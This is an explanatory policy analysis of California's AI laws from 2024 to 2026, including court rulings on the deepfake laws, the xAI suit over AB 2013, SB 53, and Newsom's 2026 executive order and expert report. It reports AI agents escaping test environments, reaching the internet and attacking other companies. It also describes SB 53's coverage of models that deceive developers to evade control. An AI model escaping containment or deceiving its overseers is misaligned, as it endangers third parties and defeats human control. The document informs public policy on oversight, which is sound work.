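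Mendez made his decision final on 29 August 2025 in *Kohls v. Bonta*, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California. He accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, but found that AB 2839 restricted more speech than necessary. He also found that it favored some speech over other speech, because it punished deceptive content that could harm a candidate but not deceptive content that could help one. He considered the law too vague, too. The state's lawyer would not say whether it covered the Kamala Harris parody that had led to the suit, even though that kind of video had prompted Newsom to sign the law. The order stops the state from enforcing AB 2839 against Kohls and two other plaintiffs. Anyone else the state sued could cite the ruling, but the order doesn't protect them directly.

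AB 2655, which required platforms to remove or label election deepfakes, failed for a different reason. X Corp. and the video platform Rumble argued that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from much liability for what their users post. Mendez agreed at a hearing on 5 August 2025. The *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) permanently barred the state from enforcing the law against those two companies.

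The state then went further and agreed not to enforce AB 2655 against any provider of an interactive computer service. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (2025) names Facebook, Instagram and YouTube among these providers. The law applies only to large online platforms, so the state can enforce it against practically no one. The agreement ends if the Ninth Circuit overturns the judgment on appeal. The state appealed on 19 September 2025, and the two sides filed briefs in January and March 2026, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, a page by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Kohls. It is unclear whether the Ninth Circuit has ruled since.

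Neither of these two laws addressed catastrophic risk, so their loss doesn't affect the argument about it. Their loss does weaken the case that the package was effective regulation, because election deepfakes were among the demonstrable harms Newsom had chosen to act on. The rulings don't affect AB 2355, the disclosure rule for political committees.

In 2025 the Legislature amended SB 942 through AB 853, which delayed its start from January to August 2026 and added duties for large platforms, sites that host AI systems, and makers of cameras and other recording devices. Another amendment, SB 1000, became law on 30 September 2026, weeks after the original duties took effect. In *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), the Office of the Governor of California described the change as strengthening the act.

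Morrison Foerster reported that SB 1000 removed the threshold of a million users, so the law now also applies to small developers. It also reported that hidden marks must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove. SB 1000 dropped the duty to offer users a visible label. A developer that knows a licensee has changed a system so that it no longer complies must end the license or warn the licensee within 72 hours. If the licensee still does not comply, the developer must report it to the attorney general.

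AB 2013 remains in force, although Elon Musk's company xAI is suing to have it struck down. xAI filed the suit on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, and called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company argues that the law compels it to speak, takes its property without compensation and is too vague. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend enforcement while the case continued. Popular AI reported that he treated the disclosures as probably commercial speech, which the Constitution protects less strongly, and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win.

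The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision by 28 November. It is considering only whether to suspend the law temporarily, so the constitutional questions may take much longer to settle. The Knight Institute, which works on free speech, filed a brief supporting California because it believes the public needs to know more about how companies build these systems (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

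xAI's lawsuit suggests that AB 2013 is more than symbolic, since the company probably wouldn't challenge a law that placed no real burden on it. But California has defended the law partly by arguing that it requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a trade secret it would have to reveal. Requiring less detail makes the law easier to defend, but it also means outsiders learn less from the disclosures. A broad ruling for xAI could also threaten other laws that require AI developers to publish information, including SB 53.

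## What Newsom did about frontier models after the veto

When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom promised to take up catastrophic risk again in the next legislative session. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, which requires developers of frontier models to publish how they manage that risk. The law left out most of the rules that could have stopped a company from releasing a dangerous model. In 2026, after AI agents escaped from test environments and attacked other companies' systems, Newsom began asking for some of the missing protections.

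### The experts' report

The three experts Newsom named on the day of the veto were Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's institute for human-centered AI; Jennifer Chayes, dean of computing at UC Berkeley; and Tino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court. Their group published a draft report in March 2025. According to KALW's *California proposes recommendations for AI legislation* (2025), the group asked lawmakers to consider making AI companies disclose risks, having an independent third party evaluate models, protecting whistleblowers, and assessing whether a system is needed for reporting harmful models to the government.

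The Governor of California (2025) announced the final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) on 17 June. The report draws on historical analysis, simulations and empirical research. Pasadena Now's *Newsom's New AI Report Could Shape Legislation* (2025) reported that it kept the draft's emphasis on transparency, whistleblower protections and independent audits.

SB 1047 had contained a version of all four measures. None of them would forbid a release or require a way to shut a model down, so the group had mostly endorsed the parts of SB 1047 that produce information. This fits Newsom's demand for evidence, because AI companies hold most of the evidence about what their models can do, and a state that wants to base its rules on that evidence must first get them to share it.

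Kloczko had seen Li's appointment as a sign of deference to the industry. The report does little to support that suspicion, since its call for outside audits went further than the law Newsom signed three months later.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in SB 1047, and counts any later fine-tuning toward the total. It has no cost threshold. Its main duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

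The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
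- evading the control of its developer or user.

A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it tests for these risks, reduces them and protects its models from theft. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model. Frontier developers of any size have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, but must alert law enforcement within 24 hours if the threat is imminent (Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025).

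| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write it before training, follow it and publish a redacted copy | Write, follow and publish it, and review it every year |
| Testing | Assess the risk of critical harm before release | Explain the testing methods, and summarize the results at release |
| Dangerous models | Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | No ban |
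| Shutdown | Be able to shut the model down fully | No duty |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None, but disclose how far outside evaluators took part |
| Incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent |
| Models used inside the company | No separate reports | Send the state summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees and contractors | Protection for employees who manage critical safety risks |
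| Enforcement | Damages, court orders, and penalties tied to the cost of training | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation |

SB 53 is stronger than SB 1047 in a few respects. The state gets regular information about models that companies use internally but have not released, which matters if the most capable systems are among them. The attorney general can also seek a penalty when a large developer fails to follow its own framework or makes a false statement about catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt. SB 1047 reserved its largest penalties for actual harm or an imminent threat.

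But SB 53 dropped the ban on dangerous releases, the shutdown capability, the yearly audits and the power to sue for damages. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed that requirement.

SB 53 would require the company in the earlier example, whose model is good at attacking power grids, to publish a framework and follow it if it had $500 million in revenue. The company could still lawfully release the model as long as its own framework allowed that. The model might also fall outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. That definition seems to exclude a model that writes attack code for a human hacker, which SB 1047 would have covered.

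### A first step, or too little?

SB 53 is also hard to reconcile with Newsom's objection that SB 1047 judged models by their size rather than their use. It kept the same computing threshold and added a revenue test that exempts more companies from the main duties, and those duties don't depend on whether a model operates in a high-risk setting. This supports those who doubted that the gap in coverage was Newsom's real objection in 2024. He more likely objected to the weight of the duties, since that changed most between the bill he vetoed and the law he signed.

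The revenue test can also miss a company that raises billions of dollars from investors and trains a very capable model before it earns much. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of frontier AI, wanted companies that spend heavily on AI research to count as large developers, whatever their revenue. Its statement appears in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of favorable reactions to Newsom's later proposals.

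In the same collection, Xavier Becerra, who won the election to succeed Newsom, criticized California's existing law. He said the state had the first frontier AI safety law in the country but not yet the strongest, and added, "The companies building this technology do not get to grade their own safety." Others had already wanted a tougher regulator. In January 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) analyzed a proposed ballot measure to create an independent state commission with authority over frontier AI companies.

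Supporters regard SB 53 as a compromise that could become law. Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, and in 2024 he complained that the governor's office did not engage with him. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Governor of California, 2025), he thanked Newsom's administration for working with him to refine SB 53. Li, Cuéllar and Chayes said the law "moves us towards" their report's principle of "trust but verify". "Towards" seems right, because SB 53 requires companies to disclose a good deal but does not require outside verification.

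The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to it every year, based in part on technological developments. This partly addresses Anthropic's point in 2024 that rules for such a new field should be adaptable.

### New laws and a new order in 2026

In September 2026 Newsom signed two bills on outside verification of AI. SB 813 establishes a framework for independent verification organizations, which can assess AI models for safety and risk, according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

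Curi (2026) reported in *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed both bills. The two laws make it easier to find a qualified auditor, but they do not appear to require frontier developers to hire one. Newsom next asked how the state could require that.

On 18 September he ordered the Government Operations Agency and the emergency office to recommend changes in state law by 16 November. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, described four subjects:

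- placing outside safety evaluators at AI companies
- requiring independent verification of the safety frameworks that companies publish under SB 53
- requiring a "kill switch" to shut a model down in an emergency
- making companies report more kinds of incidents, including a range of cases in which they lose control of a model.

The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) followed several incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments, reached the open internet and carried out cyberattacks on other websites and companies. Its recitals also mention apparent attempts by individuals to make bioweapons with AI products. In 2024, Newsom could have called the conduct described in his order hypothetical, although none of these events was a mass-casualty attack.

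The incidents also exposed a weakness in SB 53. Under that law, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. An agent that escapes and hacks a company will usually cause neither. The developer might still have to report the escape, but only if the model deceived it to get around its controls and this showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. SB 1047 would have covered a model acting on its own without a user's request if that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. It would probably have caught more of these cases and caught them sooner.

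### The November report

Newsom appointed a new group of advisers for this work. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) names Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich, three professors who study technology and governance. The Government Operations Agency consulted them and the emergency office, and Newsom released the agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November.

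The report recommends that the state, not the companies, set baseline safety standards for AI developers. Independent bodies would test models and verify compliance throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would need a verified plan for containing a dangerous model, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input.

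These proposals go beyond SB 1047 in some ways. The vetoed bill required companies to be able to shut down their models but largely left them to decide when, whereas the report would let the state order a shutdown. SB 1047 also had no equivalent of the cap on self-improvement, which the state could impose if automated AI research created a material risk of catastrophe. The campaign group AI Special Session's *Newsom* quotes the report as saying, "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately," though Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI summarized that part, half in jest, as "BANNING" self-improvement. AI Special Session wants a cap now because it fears it will be too late once the danger is clear.

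Bullock otherwise praised the report but noted that it leaves the Legislature to decide who chooses and pays the verifiers. This matters because a verifier that depends on a company for its income has a reason to be lenient.

By early December 2026, only SB 53, SB 813 and AB 1405 were law. The September order binds state agencies, not AI companies. Everything in the November report was still a proposal, including the baseline standards, the compulsory outside checks, the wider incident reports, the shutdown power and the cap.

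### Will there be a special session?

Newsom, who leaves office in January 2027, first raised the possibility of a special legislative session on AI in September. On 23 November he told the Sacramento Press Club, "I would love to do it. But I need a partner," according to The San Francisco Focal's *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026). By "partner" he meant the Legislature's leaders. Miller (2026), in *Does Gavin Newsom have any regrets?*, called the session a long shot.

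On 1 December Newsom sounded even less hopeful. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reported that he would ideally like a special session, which would let the new laws take effect sooner. But the new Legislature was not due to be sworn in until 7 December, so Becerra was more likely to call one. Newsom planned instead to issue another executive order the following week, so that agencies could do the administrative work before the laws passed.

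He said four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report. He did not name them, but State Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill on the pace of AI development, and State Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, has proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations.

The outcome therefore depends largely on Becerra. In September, CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026) reported that neither he nor his Republican opponent, Steve Hilton, had committed to firm policies on AI safety. By November, Becerra was promising to move quickly on standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority".

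### Patience or a change of mind?

Newsom's supporters can argue that he did what he said he would. He asked experts for advice, signed a law that followed much of it, and proposed stricter rules when there was stronger evidence of danger. Someone can consistently think that a shutdown requirement was premature in 2024 and necessary in 2026, after agents had escaped from their test environments.

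The danger was foreseeable, which weakens this defense. SB 1047 covered models that act with little human oversight, and Anthropic had warned Newsom in 2024 that serious misuse might be only a few years away. The shutdown requirement he vetoed would have been in force since January 2025, while the one he now favors is still a proposal. It is much less clear whether SB 1047 would have prevented the incidents, because being able to turn a model off does not stop it from escaping.

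The bills Newsom signed in 2024 left a gap. His return to frontier models can be read as conceding this, but he had already admitted it with the promise he made on the day of the veto, so SB 53 was not a reversal. The September 2026 order, which Kuang called a "change of tune", looks much more like one because it revived a shutdown requirement and outside checks that he had rejected two years before.

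Newsom also had less risk of a confrontation when he proposed in 2026 what much of the industry had fought in 2024. Several industry leaders had endorsed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development, and Curi noted that leading AI companies were already working toward kill switches.

He was also preparing to run for president in 2028, and potential rivals were taking up the issue. Kamala Harris called for slowing advanced AI development, and Governor J.B. Pritzker promoted an Illinois bill that would require a yearly outside report on whether developers follow their own safety frameworks. California had no such requirement. Newsom's ambitions may explain his timing, but they do not make the incidents less real or the proposed safeguards less useful.
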